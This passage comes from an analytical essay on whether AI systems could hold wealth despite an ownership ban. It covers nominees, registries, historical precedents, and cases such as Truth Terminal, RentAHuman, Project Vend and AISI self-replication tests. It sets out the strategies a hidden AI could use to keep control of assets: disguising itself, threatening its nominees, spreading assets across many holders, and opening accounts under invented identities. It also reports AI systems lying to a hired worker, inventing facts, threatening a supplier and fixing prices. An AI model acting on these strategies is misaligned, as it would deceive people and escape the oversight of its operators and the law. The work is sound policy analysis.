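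By revoking a system's certificate, a court could end its control of assets without having to chase them. The system behind Nadia's flats would lose control of them even though she still had title. But the court would first have to know that the system existed, and a system that acts only through Nadia may never need a certificate, because she does all the business in her own name. A directed trust has the same gap if a human adviser passes on the system's choices. Revocation is more useful against a shell company whose system deals with customers directly. It could also reach a compliant operator's system, but a court would normally have no reason to act until the system caused harm.

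### Refusing systems that nobody answers for

Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026), in *Law at the Speed of AI*, would keep AI systems as property and try to stop them from operating without a responsible person. Their November 2026 design, the Autonomy Under Law Architecture (AULA), responds to a gap in current technical standards, which can confirm that an AI agent exists and had permission to act but not who is legally responsible for it.

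Under AULA, an independent registry would record each AI system as a legal object tied to one or more identified legal persons. It would have to refuse any system without a clear owner. Each registered system would also have a "smart legal instrument", a legal document that software can check whenever the system acts. Petra's instrument might let the system book repairs but not buy a flat without her approval. The check can also take account of current legislation, so if lawmakers required a human decision for every purchase of land, the check could apply the new rule straight away.

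The system's authority would come from the person it was tied to. If Petra died or gave the system up, that authority would lapse until somebody else took responsibility. The design also includes a way to revoke authority, which Blycha and colleagues call a "legal kill switch". The arrested-ship model deals with a system that has already lost its owner and caused harm, whereas AULA is meant to make the system stop before then.

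An unregistered system would stop gaining wealth only if other people refused to deal with it. Blycha and colleagues therefore discuss making registration a condition of taking part in the economy, and want organisations to admit only registered agents. They list participants outside the framework as one of its limits. They also cite an Anthropic report from October 2026 that AI models may be able to copy themselves without access to a data centre, which would make it harder to stop an unregistered system by cutting off its hosting.

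AULA does the most to address the compliant operator, because it can restrict a system's everyday decisions. But Petra would choose many of the restrictions herself, and could make them loose unless legislation set a minimum. A trust's adviser would have to register the system he used, and the trust instrument could require him to decide on large investments himself.

The registry would have more trouble with nominees and shell companies. Nadia could register the system as her own. A company is also a legal person, so under the paper's basic description the responsible party could be a shell company, perhaps even one of Bayern's companies with no members. The A-corp is stricter because it must have identifiable human owners.

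| Route | Income and liability go to the party behind the system | The system itself bears duties | Every system needs a registered owner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paid nominee | Reached if someone proves the link | Mostly missed, because the nominee does the business | Missed if the nominee registers the system as hers |
| Shell company | Reached if someone can trace the system's maker | Reached if a court can identify the system | Missed if the shell company can be the registered owner |
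| Trust with a directed trustee | Mostly missed, because beneficiaries have rights to the assets | Mostly missed if a human adviser passes on the choices | Partly reached, through limits on the adviser's system |
| Compliant operator | Missed, because the operator already owns the assets | Reached only after harm | Reached if legislation limits what the system may do alone |

### The owner who approves everything

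Petra could satisfy all of these proposals without making any decisions. She already owns what the system earns and accepts the liability, so accession would change nothing. She is alive and easy to find, so a court would not need to treat the system like a ship. Under AULA she would be the registered owner, and the records would show that she had approved every purchase.

Fagan offers no reply and seems not to regard her behaviour as a problem. He expects company directors to check less as AI systems become more capable than people, and thinks they might eventually meet their duties by making sure the software is up to date. Similarly, nobody expects an accountant to redo a calculator's sums by hand. The comparison is reasonable for tax returns, which have right answers, but less reassuring for decisions about what a company's profits should be used for, which the owner's wishes are supposed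 to settle.

Leibo and colleagues take the danger more seriously. They describe a person whose AI assistant first manages her diary, then drafts her emails and eventually suggests her goals, until she is only a "passive approver" of its plans. They also worry that people will face so many identity checks that they approve requests without looking, and that poor people will sell their credentials to wealthy AI systems. Credentials that nobody can transfer would stop Nadia from handing over her identity, but she could still use it exactly as the AI system told her to.

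One of the paper's designs would also require another party to accept a duty to monitor each system, and that supervisor could face milder sanctions if the system caused harm. This would give the supervisor a reason to look for danger, but it would give Petra little reason to ask whether she really wanted a fourth flat.

Blycha and colleagues come closer to an answer. Their design moves some human judgement earlier, to when people write the rules that the software will check, so less depends on whether Petra is paying attention on a particular afternoon. They also argue that unpredictable behaviour is a foreseeable risk of using an AI agent, so a director could not escape liability by saying the system surprised her, and could not responsibly deploy it without limiting its authority and keeping a way to revoke it. They apply similar reasoning to AI agents that staff use without permission,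 since directors ought to know about the risk even if they don't know about the agents.

This would encourage directors to set limits, but, like Ohio's duty of oversight, it has the most force after somebody suffers harm.

Petra's approval record would not settle whether she was in control. If she had approved 500 proposals and rejected none, she might not be reading them, or they might all have been good. An auditor could test her by slipping in a proposal that any attentive owner would refuse, such as a flat at twice its market price. She would fail if she signed it. If she refused, the auditor would know she read the prices, but the system might still be deciding everything else.

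## How reliable and how costly a human proxy is

An AI system that runs Petra's flats depends on her lack of interest, because she can take the money whenever she likes. To get assets with no human claim on them, a system would need a proxy more like Nadia, who has title and knows that the benefit isn't meant for her. She might keep the assets anyway. Supporters of a ban expect this risk to make proxies too expensive to use, while LoPucki expects front men to be easy to find. Both may be right, because someone who readily agrees to be a proxy can still be hard to trust.

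### Why Nadia might keep the flats

Suppose an AI system acting for its own purposes has put £1 million of flats in Nadia's name and pays her 5 per cent of their value each year. If Petra were the hidden party, a court could make Nadia hand over the flats. The system can't go to court. Its operator might be able to, but would then have the flats itself, so the system would lose them either way. If nobody can trace an operator, Nadia probably keeps them, because her name is on the register.

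Nadia therefore gets £50,000 a year if she stays honest, but she could take about £1 million this year by selling the flats. If the flats never rose in value, she would have to stay honest for twenty years to earn that much.

A system that invests well gives Nadia a reason to put off stealing the assets, but it also leaves her more to steal each year. Suppose the assets earn 20 per cent a year and she takes her 5 per cent of the balance at the end of each year, so that they grow by 14 per cent. Over ten years she would collect about £1.16 million in fees, and there would then be £3.7 million to steal. The system is most at risk when growth slows or when Nadia wants to retire.

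The nominee also has to believe that the system will still be paying her in ten years. Salib and Goldstein (2026) point out that people can turn off a model like GPT-4 instantly if it does not do what they want, and they cite OpenAI's announcement in January 2026 that it was retiring several older models. A nominee who thinks her client may disappear next year has little reason to care about fees in year ten.

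The system could put the flats in a holding company, a workaround that *AIs as Economic Agents* describes, and make Nadia only its director. The company could sue her if she stole from it. But a company normally has an owner, who can take the money without stealing it. Unless the system can use one of Bayern's ownerless companies, it has replaced the risk that Nadia steals the money with the risk that an owner notices it and takes it.

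### What might keep her honest

*Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020) describes the standard theory of cooperation without courts. People who expect to deal with each other again have a reason to cooperate now, because each wants to be known as someone who will cooperate later. Reputation seems to support a lot of human trade and lending. A professional nominee with forty clients might lose the rest if they learned that she had robbed one. But a hidden AI system cannot complain in public without drawing attention to itself. It could warn other AI systems anonymously, though they would need some way to tell a genuine complaint from one that a rival nominee had paid for.

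Interviewed by Filan (2025) in *Peter Salib on AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib agrees that reputation matters a lot in the ordinary economy, but he thinks it builds on law. Communities that manage without courts, such as those in Robert Ellickson's book *Order Without Law*, tend to be small and close-knit, and their members repeatedly make small deals with each other. He asks Filan to imagine Apple with no right to complain when the people who have the passwords to its bank accounts take all the money. An AI system with a few thousand pounds and one regular helper might manage well enough on trust. If Salib is right, trust would become less reliable as the sums grew and the system had to deal with more strangers, which is when the authorities would have most reason to worry about the system.

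A nominee who believed in what the system was doing would cost less than one who worked for money. There is some evidence that AI systems can win people over. Salib and Goldstein describe CICERO, a program that plays the strategy game Diplomacy better than the average human, partly by drawing people into alliances that it later breaks. Keeping a nominee loyal for ten years is much harder than keeping an ally for one game, because over that time she can talk to friends, read the news and change her mind. A believer might also decide that she knew better than the system how to spend the money on the cause.

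The system might do better to conceal that it is an AI. ACAMS Today, an anti-money-laundering publication, considers the possibility that an AI agent could remotely hire a nominee to open a company in person, and notes that this would involve at least one human. Nadia might think she was working for a rich recluse with good lawyers, and most people would hesitate to rob such a client. That deterrent would last until a nominee stole something and faced no legal action. A system with many nominees could survive that if they did not know each other.

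The system could also threaten to report Nadia. This threat is weak before she steals the assets, because the system might lose them if it reports her. After she steals them, it has much less to lose by sending the police an anonymous tip, so she should expect one. But the threat works only if she has something to hide. Ohio's House Bill 469 doesn't make it an offence to hold assets on an AI system's instructions, so there might be nothing to report except unpaid tax.

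If a legislature made Nadia's role a crime, she would want a higher fee for the risk, and the system would have more leverage over her. The police would too, because they could offer her leniency if she talked. Criminal gangs also use violence to control front men, but an AI system would have to hire someone to do that, and would then have to trust one more person.

Several nominees could hold title jointly, so that none could sell without the others and a thief would need accomplices. Or the system could divide its assets among many nominees, so that no single theft was ruinous. Both methods involve more people who might talk. If each of 50 nominees had a 2 per cent chance of going to the authorities in a given year, the chance that at least one did would be 64 per cent.

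Software can do part of this job for digital assets. *The Agent Economy* (2026) argues that a machine cannot rely on shame, prison or fines to make others trust it, so smart contracts are the only way to enforce agreements with AI agents. In Nadia's case, a smart contract could refuse to release any cryptocurrency unless both she and the system approved the payment. She could block a payment, but she couldn't take the balance for herself. The contract could not evict her from a flat, because the Land Registry would still list her as the owner.

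### What a proxy costs

An invented example shows how much these problems would slow a system down. Let *r* be the yearly return on the assets, *f* the nominees' fee as a share of the balance, and *d* the share that nominees steal each year. Each year the balance is multiplied by:

(1 + *r*)(1 − *f*)(1 − *d*)

Suppose the return is 20 per cent and the fee and the theft rate are both 5 per cent. The system starts with £1 million, which grows to £1.2 million. The nominees take £60,000 in fees, leaving £1.14 million, and the dishonest ones steal another £57,000, leaving £1.083 million. The system's wealth is therefore multiplied by 1.20 × 0.95 × 0.95 = 1.083 each year.

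After ten years the system has £2.2 million. With secure title and no nominees it would have £6.2 million. Unreliable proxies have cost it nearly two-thirds of what it could have had, but its assets have still more than doubled. They stop growing only if the yearly factor falls to 1, which happens when:

*d* = 1 − 1 / ((1 + *r*)(1 − *f*))

With a return of 20 per cent and a fee of 5 per cent, that is about 12 per cent a year. Filan guesses that the informal arrangements in his own life, such as promises to come to a social event, work about 80 per cent of the time. If nominees were that unreliable every year, the system's assets would shrink. It is unclear whether people would be more or less reliable when holding £1 million than when promising to come to a social event.

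The result depends heavily on how well the system invests. The fee is 5 per cent throughout the table, and the theft rate in the third column is also fixed at 5 per cent.

| Yearly return | £1 million after ten years with secure title | £1 million after ten years through nominees | Theft rate at which growth stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7% | £2.0 million | £0.7 million | 1.6% |
| 10% | £2.6 million | £0.9 million | 4.3% |
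| 20% | £6.2 million | £2.2 million | 12% |
| 50% | £58 million | £21 million | 30% |

A ban would stop a system that invested no better than an ordinary landlord, because it would lose money by using nominees. But people fear systems that earn much higher returns, and one that earned 50 per cent a year could lose a quarter of its assets to theft annually and still grow.

High returns rarely last, however, because the best opportunities run out as an investor gets bigger. With the fee and the theft rate both at 5 per cent, the assets stop growing once the return drops below about 11 per cent. If the system had secure title, its assets would keep growing at any positive return. Expensive proxies could limit how much wealth an AI system accumulates, even if they don't prevent it from starting to accumulate it.

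The system could also pay its proxies more to discourage theft. If raising the fee from 5 to 8 per cent cut theft from 5 to 1 per cent, the yearly growth factor would rise from 1.083 to 1.093. The gain would disappear at a fee of about 9 per cent. Treating fees and theft as independent therefore makes proxies look slightly worse than they would be for a system that chose its fees well.

The theft rate is also an average, and a system with only one nominee would do either better or worse than that. If Nadia held everything and had a 5 per cent chance each year of taking all of it, the system would have a 60 per cent chance of having £3.7 million after ten years and a 40 per cent chance of having nothing. Using many nominees makes the outcome more predictable, but it also means more people who might reveal the arrangement.

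A ban therefore works as a cost, which stops AI systems from building up wealth if proxies cost more than the systems can earn, and otherwise slows them down. Most of this cost comes from the default rule, but a ban would prevent AI systems from avoiding it through a registered route, where tax would be the main yearly deduction instead. Money that dishonest nominees steal returns to human control, which serves the ban's purpose if the only concern is how much wealth AI systems direct.

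Nobody has measured how much nominees for AI systems charge or how often they steal. The nearest evidence comes from people and institutions that were legally barred from owning property but kept using it through others.

### Land held for the medieval Church

In 1279 Edward I of England restricted gifts and sales of land to the Church. Fordham's *Statute of Mortmain, 1279* explains that the aim was to stop land from passing to immortal institutions, where the Crown could not control or tax it. A lord could collect payments when a landholder died and an heir took over, but a monastery never died, and neither would an AI system that owned land.

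The statute's drafters expected evasion. As translated in *Edward I*, the statute forbade anyone to appropriate land "artfully and craftily" so that it came into mortmain, the "dead hand" of an institution such as the Church. The penalty was to forfeit the land.

According to *Mortmain*, an encyclopaedia article from 1815, donors got round this by transferring land to nominees, called feoffees, who held title while a religious house took the profits. The Church could trust feoffees not to keep the profits partly because clergymen then ran the courts of equity, which held that a feoffee was bound in conscience to account for them.

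Parliament closed this route in 1391. Under the statute, as printed in the Ames Foundation's *The Age of Equity*, anyone who held land for the use of "men of religion" had until Michaelmas to obtain a licence from the king and the lords of the land, or to sell the land for some other use. Otherwise they forfeited it. The statute also applied to land that people held for guilds and fraternities. The law took 112 years to cover nominees, and even then it allowed the arrangement under licence, which was in effect a registered route. Kings increasingly used such licences to raise money.

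Ordinary families used feoffees too, and risked losing their land if the feoffees refused to give it up. The father of Thomas Messynden the younger gave four men, two of them parsons, title to land at Healing in Lincolnshire, worth £10 a year, on condition that they transferred it to Thomas when he turned 18. By Thomas's account, when he asked for the land they refused and said they would keep it for themselves. Around 1420 he petitioned the chancellor, who could grant relief that the common law courts would not, and told him that he had no remedy in those courts.

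This is only one side's account of a single dispute, but it is a reason to be wary of relying on several nominees to watch each other. All four refused together, including two clergymen.

Chancery, the chancellor's court, gradually made feoffees safer to use. In a 1453 case, judges took the view that someone in Thomas's position could pursue his feoffee there, as well as anyone to whom the feoffee had passed the land on trust, but not someone who had received it in good faith. The common law courts remained unhelpful. In 1464 a feoffee sued the man he held land for, accusing him of cutting its trees and trampling its grass. One judge said the man's defence would succeed in Chancery but not in the court hearing the case.

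By the end of the fifteenth century, people held almost all the land in England through feoffees, according to the reference article *Statute of Uses*. Landholders had strong reasons to do this, because it avoided payments to the Crown and could protect land from debts and felony convictions. Chancery's willingness to enforce the arrangement must have helped. The Crown lost so much revenue that Henry VIII tried to recover it with the Statute of Uses in 1536.

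An AI system under a ban would be in Thomas Messynden's position at common law, but with no chancellor to petition. The success of English feoffees therefore makes evasion look easier than it would be for AI systems. But evasion by AI systems would also be harder to detect. Everyone in a village knew which monastery got the rent, so officials enforcing the 1391 statute had somewhere to start. Officials enforcing a ban on AI ownership would lack that lead, because the neighbours of Nadia's flats would see only Nadia.

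### Farmland in California

California's alien land laws are a more recent case, with better figures. The 1913 law barred "aliens ineligible to citizenship" from owning farmland or leasing it for more than three years. In practice that meant Asian immigrants, whom federal law barred from becoming citizens, and the chief target was Japanese farmers. The Equal Justice Initiative reports that Ulysses Webb, the state attorney general who helped write the law, acknowledged in a speech that year that the real motive was race. The state was wronging people who had every right to farm. Their experience is relevant here only because it shows how a ban on ownership works when its targets can use other people's names.

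At first the law was easy to get round. Immigrants rented land from sympathetic neighbours or bought it in their children's names, as Densho's *Anti-Japanese Land Laws* describes. Aoki explains that the children could own land because the Supreme Court had decided in 1898 that children born to immigrants on American soil were citizens. Other immigrants formed farming corporations that held the title while they held shares, according to the encyclopaedia entry *Alien Land Laws*. Suzuki (2004) notes in *Important or Impotent?* that researchers generally agree the 1913 law had little impact. Japanese farmers increased the acreage they owned in the following years, helped by high wartime demand for food.

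In 1920 a majority of voters in every county approved a tougher law that banned leasing and outlawed the methods people had used to avoid the first one. The legislature kept adding to it. *Landless by Law* (Higgs, 1978) lists a 1923 amendment that treated sharecropping agreements as an interest in land and a 1927 amendment that required people whose citizenship was in dispute to prove they were eligible.

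Historians disagree about how well this worked. Suzuki concludes that Japanese American farming declined after 1920 by more than the general farm downturn can explain, which suggests that closing the loopholes had an effect. Census figures that Higgs cites show the number of Japanese aliens in rural areas falling from 18,479 in 1920 to 8,915 in 1940, a drop of 52 per cent. At best, that is an upper limit on the law's effect. The figure counts people of all ages rather than farms, and it would have fallen anyway as immigrants grew old, moved to towns or handed over to their children, especially after Congress cut off Japanese immigration in 1924.

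The state did not enforce the law very actively. Higgs mentions a count of only 16 reported cases between 1920 and 1940 in which the state tried to take land under these laws, though there were probably others that nobody appealed. He also quotes letters from the historian Masakazu Iwata, whose father farmed in southern California. In the 1920s Iwata's father may have needed a friend, a banker called Walker, to sign the lease papers, but by the end of the decade he was renting land on an oral promise, with no apparent trouble.

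In the best-known case, California tried to seize land that the Oyama family had put in the name of their American-born son Fred. The US Supreme Court ruled for the family in *Oyama v. California* (1948), which EBSCO's *Alien land laws and the Supreme Court* describes as the landmark case that recognised these laws as racially discriminatory.

The Californian evidence partly supports both sides. A law aimed mainly at title did very little, as LoPucki would expect. A later law that also covered leases and companies probably reduced farming, even though the state rarely took anyone to court. Perhaps the threat of a lawsuit was enough to deter landlords and lenders. Ohio's bill has no comparable power to seize land, so in that respect it is weaker than either Californian law.

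The farmers also had much better nominees than an AI system could expect. A daughter who held title to the family farm loved her parents and would probably inherit the farm one day, so the theft rate must have been close to zero. If the 1920 law reduced farming even so, a similar law might do more against AI systems, which would have to rely on strangers. But it might also do less, because a farmer needs a particular field and has to work it in plain view, while an AI system could move its money into assets that are much harder to see.

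### The Roman slave's fund

Roman law let slaves do business openly, even though they were property and could not own anything. Nobody could enforce an agreement against a slave, so in principle it was foolish to trade with one, but masters wanted slaves to run shops and ships for them. SCL's *Intelligent Agents and Internet Commerce in Ancient Rome*, in which Andrew Katz compares slaves with software agents, describes the solution as a balance between protecting masters from being ruined by a slave's mistakes and giving the people who traded with slaves some assurance that they would be paid.

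The main device was the *peculium*, a fund that the slave managed as if it were his own, although his master kept title to it. Leibo and colleagues model their proposal for AI systems on this fund. If it held 1,000 silver coins and the slave owed 1,500, the master generally paid 1,000 and the creditors lost the other 500. A master who had ordered the deal could be liable for the whole debt.

Writers on AI have often used this comparison. Ugo Pagallo, a legal scholar, proposed a "digital peculium" for robots. Izumo, in *Digital Specific Property of Robots*, takes up the idea because he thinks it is premature to make robots legal persons at their current level of technology. *Legal Personhood Contracts Part 1* reports a proposal by Diana Mocanu, a researcher at the University of Helsinki, to let sufficiently capable AI models make transactions that bind the assets assigned to them, and to subject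 the models to civil liability.

A *peculium* would remove the need for Nadia and her fee. An operator such as Petra would hold title to the fund, an AI system would run it, and anyone dealing with the system would know how much backed its promises. The authorities would know too, if the operator had to register the fund.

But the fund protects the people who trade with the system and does little for the system itself. A Roman master could take the fund back from his slave, and the slave could not sue him. Today's operators have the same power. If OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, took all the coins in a future model's digital wallet, Salib tells Filan, the law would not forbid it, because by default the coins would already be his. The system would avoid the risk that a nominee steals its assets but face the risk that its owner takes them. An obedient system has no reason to mind this,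 but a system with goals that its owner would reject might still prefer to rely on Nadia.

Cursi (2026), a professor of Roman law writing in *IA*, rejects the comparison altogether. She argues that the slave's status, as a person under a master's power, is not a meaningful parallel for deciding who is liable for what artificial entities do. The two cases also differ in practice. A Roman shopkeeper could recognise the slave he had lent money to, while an AI system may exist in thousands of copies, and it could be unclear which of them has the fund. A slave could also hope to buy his freedom with his savings, if his master agreed, which gave him a reason to look after the money. An operator could make an AI system a comparable promise, but under a ban no court would enforce it.

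## What AI systems have done so far with money and hired people

Medieval monasteries and Californian farmers already had money and knew what they wanted to own. It is less clear that this is true of any AI system. The nearest cases are a chatbot whose fans sent it cryptocurrency, a website where software can hire people for errands, and shops that companies have let AI systems run. In each case it matters who legally owned the money, who had the keys or passwords, who decided how to spend it, and what happened when the human and the system disagreed.

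### Truth Terminal

In 2024 Andy Ayrey, a researcher and artist, left two copies of Anthropic's Claude to talk to each other. According to MDZ's *Un meme, una inteligencia artificial millonaria y la nueva religión de internet*, the two copies invented a mock religion based on a notorious shock image from the early internet. Ayrey then trained another chatbot on more than 500 pages of this material, along with writing about the singularity. He called it Truth Terminal and let it post on X by itself.

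The bot posted a wish list that included money to write a book and its own servers so that it could be independent. Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist who followed the account for fun, offered it $50,000 in bitcoin with no conditions. Arkham (2024), a cryptocurrency data firm, dates the payment to July 2024.

MDZ reports that when Andreessen asked where to send the money, the bot made up a bitcoin address. Anything sent there would have been lost for good, but Ayrey set up a real wallet and corrected the post. Arkham says instead that the bot created the wallet itself. According to IQ.wiki, Ayrey later posted that he managed the wallet, so he seems to have had the keys whichever version is right.

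The bot's first purchase was access to an image-generating service, for which it paid $1,000 to Ayrey, who managed the wallet. The bot may well have asked for the service, but it could not have bought it without his help.

Most of the bot's fortune came from memecoins, which are cryptocurrencies based on jokes. Somebody else launched one called GOAT, and the bot promoted it. GOAT's total market value passed $400 million, and the bot's holdings, which included 1.93 million GOAT tokens, passed $832,000. Other people then sent the bot their own tokens. By early 2025 it had more than 500 kinds, worth $43 million on paper, according to CryptoRank. MDZ puts the fortune at $66 million.

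These figures greatly overstate what the bot could have spent. CryptoRank says that selling the donated tokens quickly would have effectively killed the projects behind them. It also describes such tokens as sent "for exposure", which suggests that many donors were advertising. The creator of a new token can give away a million of them at almost no cost, and a famous bot's name might attract buyers. Andreessen's $50,000 is better evidence of what an AI system can persuade someone to give, though he was very rich and gave it for fun.

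Ayrey said he would transfer the wallet to a trust, then set up a foundation. ChainCatcher's *Truth Terminal established a foundation and completed off-exchange trading of FARTCOIN* reports that the foundation manages the bot's wallet and intellectual property and is meant to protect the bot from outside interference. The foundation is supposed to be temporary, lasting until the bot can become an autonomous entity.

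People made the main publicly known financial decision. Ayrey and a finance committee discussed how to manage the assets without upsetting the market, and Truth Terminal's holdings of another memecoin, Fartcoin, were sold privately. Jakobson reports in *Truth Terminal Founder Sells its Fartcoin Holdings to Secure AI's Future* that Ayrey made the sale conditional on the tokens being "held responsibly".

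The bot seems unable to spend anything unless people let it, but MDZ's claim that it cannot spend a cent does not fit this sale or the $1,000 payment. As of late 2026, no later arrangement is known to have given the bot sole access to the wallet. The default rule would not have let the bot take legal ownership anyway.

There is also no known dispute between Ayrey and the bot over money. If the bot had wanted to keep its Fartcoin, it could at least have complained to its followers, which a hidden system could not do if Nadia robbed it. Ayrey may have been a more reliable proxy because he had said publicly whose money it was supposed to be.

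### How much work RentAHuman has paid for

RentAHuman, a marketplace where AI agents can hire people, opened in February 2026. An agent can search for workers or post a task, and the platform is supposed to hold the payment until the job is done. Shortly after the launch, it claimed 81,000 workers and about 80 active agents, according to The News International's *Rent-a-Human lets AI agents hire people for real world tasks*. JURIST's *A Website Puts Human Labor Up for Rent* (July 2026) gives the platform's count as 776,000 sign-ups. RentAHuman advertises more than 787,000 profiles on its page *Hire humans for any task*.

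It is hard to tell how many jobs people have completed through RentAHuman.ai. IT-Administrator's *RentAHuman.ai* repeated the platform's claim of more than 11,000 completed jobs, but Süddeutsche Zeitung's *Rentahuman* described nearly 11,000 tasks as still available.

The "completed jobs" were probably vacancies, judging by figures in *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans* (Mehta and Deshkumar, 2026). On 20 February the homepage advertised 12,049 tasks, but Mehta and Deshkumar could find only 303 public listings. One listing can ask for hundreds of workers to do the same thing, such as following an Instagram page, and the places in those 303 listings added up to exactly 12,049.

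Customers had marked 37 of the 303 listings as completed, but only two of those had a worker recorded. The study gives conflicting figures for how many listings were filled. One sentence describes 295 as at least partly filled, but the tables, which are more believable, show 168 still open, 50 cancelled and only 0.8 per cent of all places filled. One of the researchers also tried a task by following an Instagram page and sending proof, but nobody accepted the application or paid.

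The German newspaper Die Zeit reached a harsher conclusion, according to Artificial Studio's *The AI story that was too good to be true* (2026). Christopher Helm, a researcher in business informatics, found that anyone could read the platform's internal data without a password. Every profile he downloaded in February showed zero bookings, and more than 400,000 of the 500,000 were duplicates. The account is second-hand, and Artificial Studio uses it to advertise its own AI tools, but it fits Mehta and Deshkumar's figures.

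Zero bookings might not mean that nobody was paid, because the platform handles direct bookings separately from the tasks people apply for. Qazinform's *AI now hires humans for physical world tasks* includes a worker's post saying "I got paid". Reece Rogers, a WIRED reporter, offered to work for $5 an hour, but no agent contacted him. He then applied for tasks but earned nothing in two days, according to The Decoder's *Journalist rents out his body to AI agents and earns nothing*.

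According to Y Combinator's page promoting *RentAHuman*, one of the start-ups it invested in, the company had monthly recurring revenue of $20,000 within two weeks. That does not show that AI agents were spending money, because some workers paid $10 a month for a verified profile in the hope of getting more offers, and 2,000 of them would account for the whole sum.

The company also says it now collects data for AI and robotics firms and has tried an AI-managed laundromat. It may therefore have arranged much more paid work since February, but neither its website nor its Y Combinator page gives the number of paid jobs.

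### Who was doing the hiring

JURIST points out that an agent on the platform usually works for the company or developer that connected it. Under the default rule, the money belongs to that company or developer until the worker is paid. Mehta and Deshkumar traced 99 of the 303 listings to software channels. The other 204 came through the ordinary website, though an automated browser could have posted some of them.

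Even a listing that software posted may have been a human's idea. One account posted 20 tasks, typically 28 seconds apart, which suggests automation but doesn't show who wanted the work done. Another offered $90 for the design of a robot shell, with the explanation "I need a body", and 31 people applied. Mehta and Deshkumar think an AI system probably wrote that listing by itself, but a person looking for attention could easily have written the same sentence.

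In the best-known cases, the publicity seems to have come from people. A bot called Memeothy supposedly hired several humans, but three of them told Die Zeit that they had approached it themselves and made their arrangements in private messages on X. The bot took more than a week to reply to the newspaper, which would be slow for software.

An agent called Adi offered Rogers $110 to deliver flowers and marketing materials to Anthropic on behalf of an AI start-up, and sent him ten messages in a day when he hesitated. Adi may have chosen to pester him, but the start-up would have got the publicity. In Süddeutsche Zeitung's view, most of the tasks served mainly to add to the hype about AI. Alexander Liteplo, one of the site's founders, posted that it might become "the most profitable domain trade of the decade".

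When OpenAI launched GPT-4 in 2023, it described an experiment in which the model got a worker on TaskRabbit, a site for odd jobs, to solve a puzzle designed to keep bots out. The worker asked whether he was dealing with a robot, and the model claimed to have a vision impairment. Researchers had set the goal and operated the accounts, but the model came up with the lie. An AI system can therefore deceive a hired person even if it didn't plan the hiring itself.

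Several RentAHuman customers wanted people to open accounts or pose as somebody else, which is closer to what a nominee does. One offered $150 for each verified financial account, and 35 people applied. This somewhat supports LoPucki's expectation that front men would be easy to find, although the evidence suggests that humans were behind much of this recruitment.

However, the platform does not solve the problem of trusting a nominee. It can hold a worker's fee until she sends a photograph of a shop, because the photograph completes the job. Nadia would have to hold flats for years without selling them, so she would never finish proving her honesty. On RentAHuman the worker takes most of the risk, because a customer can close a task without paying after someone has done the work.

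### Shops and payment accounts

*Project Vend* (Anthropic, 2025) describes a more controlled case. For about a month in spring 2025, a Claude model ran a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. It chose the stock, set the prices and dealt with customers, while staff from Andon Labs, a firm that tests AI systems, filled the shelves. The business started with about $1,000 and ended with less than $800.

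Claude lost money by selling metal cubes for less than it had paid and by letting customers, most of whom worked for Anthropic, talk it into discounts. For a while it also told people to pay into an account that did not exist, much as Truth Terminal had invented a bitcoin address. An AI system that gives out false payment details needs people to catch its mistakes if it is to receive its income.

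Claude also got into a dispute with Andon Labs, which supplied the shop. It described a conversation with an Andon Labs employee who did not exist, and when a real employee pointed this out, it threatened to find someone else to restock the shop. It had no practical way to do so, because Andon Labs was also acting as its wholesalers. Anthropic and Andon Labs controlled the money throughout and could have closed the shop at any time.

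Anthropic reported later in 2025 that newer models and better tools had largely ended the loss-making weeks. But when the Wall Street Journal tried a similar machine in its newsroom, journalists persuaded it to give away nearly everything, including a PlayStation, and it lost more than $1,000. This kind of machine could make money when customers were reasonable, but it was much worse at keeping money from people who set out to take it. Protecting money from such people is the skill an AI system would need most if it had to manage nominees.

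Models do better in simulations. In February 2026 Andon Labs reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had turned $500 into about $8,000 over a simulated year of running vending machines. It had also agreed prices with rival operators and promised a customer a refund that it never sent. The customers and suppliers were simulated too, so the model didn't risk lawsuits, complaints to the press or losing access to its premises.

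Attempts to have agents earn a living in the open look less impressive. Gramsch's *KIs sollen autonom Geld verdienen* (2026) describes an experiment in which agents were supposed to earn money independently but mainly caused problems. A week later, thousands of bots were filling social media inboxes with offers to do research or correct texts. *KI-Agenten gehen auf Jobsuche* (2026) says they were trying to earn their "livelihood", and Heute's *KI-Bots nerven mit Jobanfragen per Spam* (2026) also reports that they expected payment. Somebody presumably set up these bots and gave them that goal, even if they appear to be fending for themselves. The number of offers also doesn't show whether anyone accepted one.

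Who can overrule an AI agent depends partly on the kind of account it has. On Ethereum, a widely used blockchain, a traditional account has a single private key, and anyone who knows the key can spend everything in the account. If a person and their AI agent both had the key, either could empty the account before the other noticed.

Newer accounts can give an agent narrower permissions, such as a spending limit or a right to pay that expires. Xia, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Web 4.0*, found that only 2 of 13 proposed Ethereum standards specifically for AI had been finalised, though developers already use many drafts. Such limits mostly help the human stay in charge. It would be more worrying if only the AI system had the key, because Petra could still switch off the computer it ran on but might never get the money back.

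Xia and colleagues also cite an estimate that blockchain-based AI agents had a total market value of $8.6 billion in December 2024. That is what investors thought the projects were worth, so it is a very poor measure of how much money the agents could direct.

### Tests of getting money and passing identity checks

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI systems, has measured some of the skills a system would need to support itself. *RepliBench* (April 2025) uses 20 groups of tasks to test whether a model could copy itself and keep running without permission, which includes obtaining money and computing power. The best of the five models tested was Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from the same generation as the shopkeeper. In 15 of the groups, it had a better than even chance of completing a task at least once in ten attempts. With the hardest versions of the tasks, this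 was true in only 9 groups. The models struggled with the identity checks that banks and other financial firms use.

Models' success rate on the Institute's self-replication tests rose from about 5 per cent in 2023 to 60 per cent two years later, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025. By then, models could pass simplified versions of the identity checks. Replicating in the real world would have required them to complete several steps in a row undetected, which the Institute thought they could not yet do. It had also seen no sign of models trying to copy themselves spontaneously. Models have become considerably more capable since, so these results probably understate what current systems could do.

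If an AI system could pass identity checks, it could open an account in the name of an invented person instead of paying Nadia. An invented nominee charges no fee and cannot steal the money. But the bank might discover the fraud and freeze the account, and the system would struggle to find anyone to contest the freeze. If it lost 5 per cent of its money to freezes each year, it would lose as much as it would to human nominees who stole 5 per cent, but it would still save the fee. Tighter identity checks might therefore do more than a ban on AI ownership to keep false nominees expensive.

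### Whether any system has kept money from its holder

No AI system is known to have kept wealth against the wishes of the human or company that held it. The answers to the four questions are similar across the main cases.

| Case | Title | Keys or passwords | Spending decisions | Disagreements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
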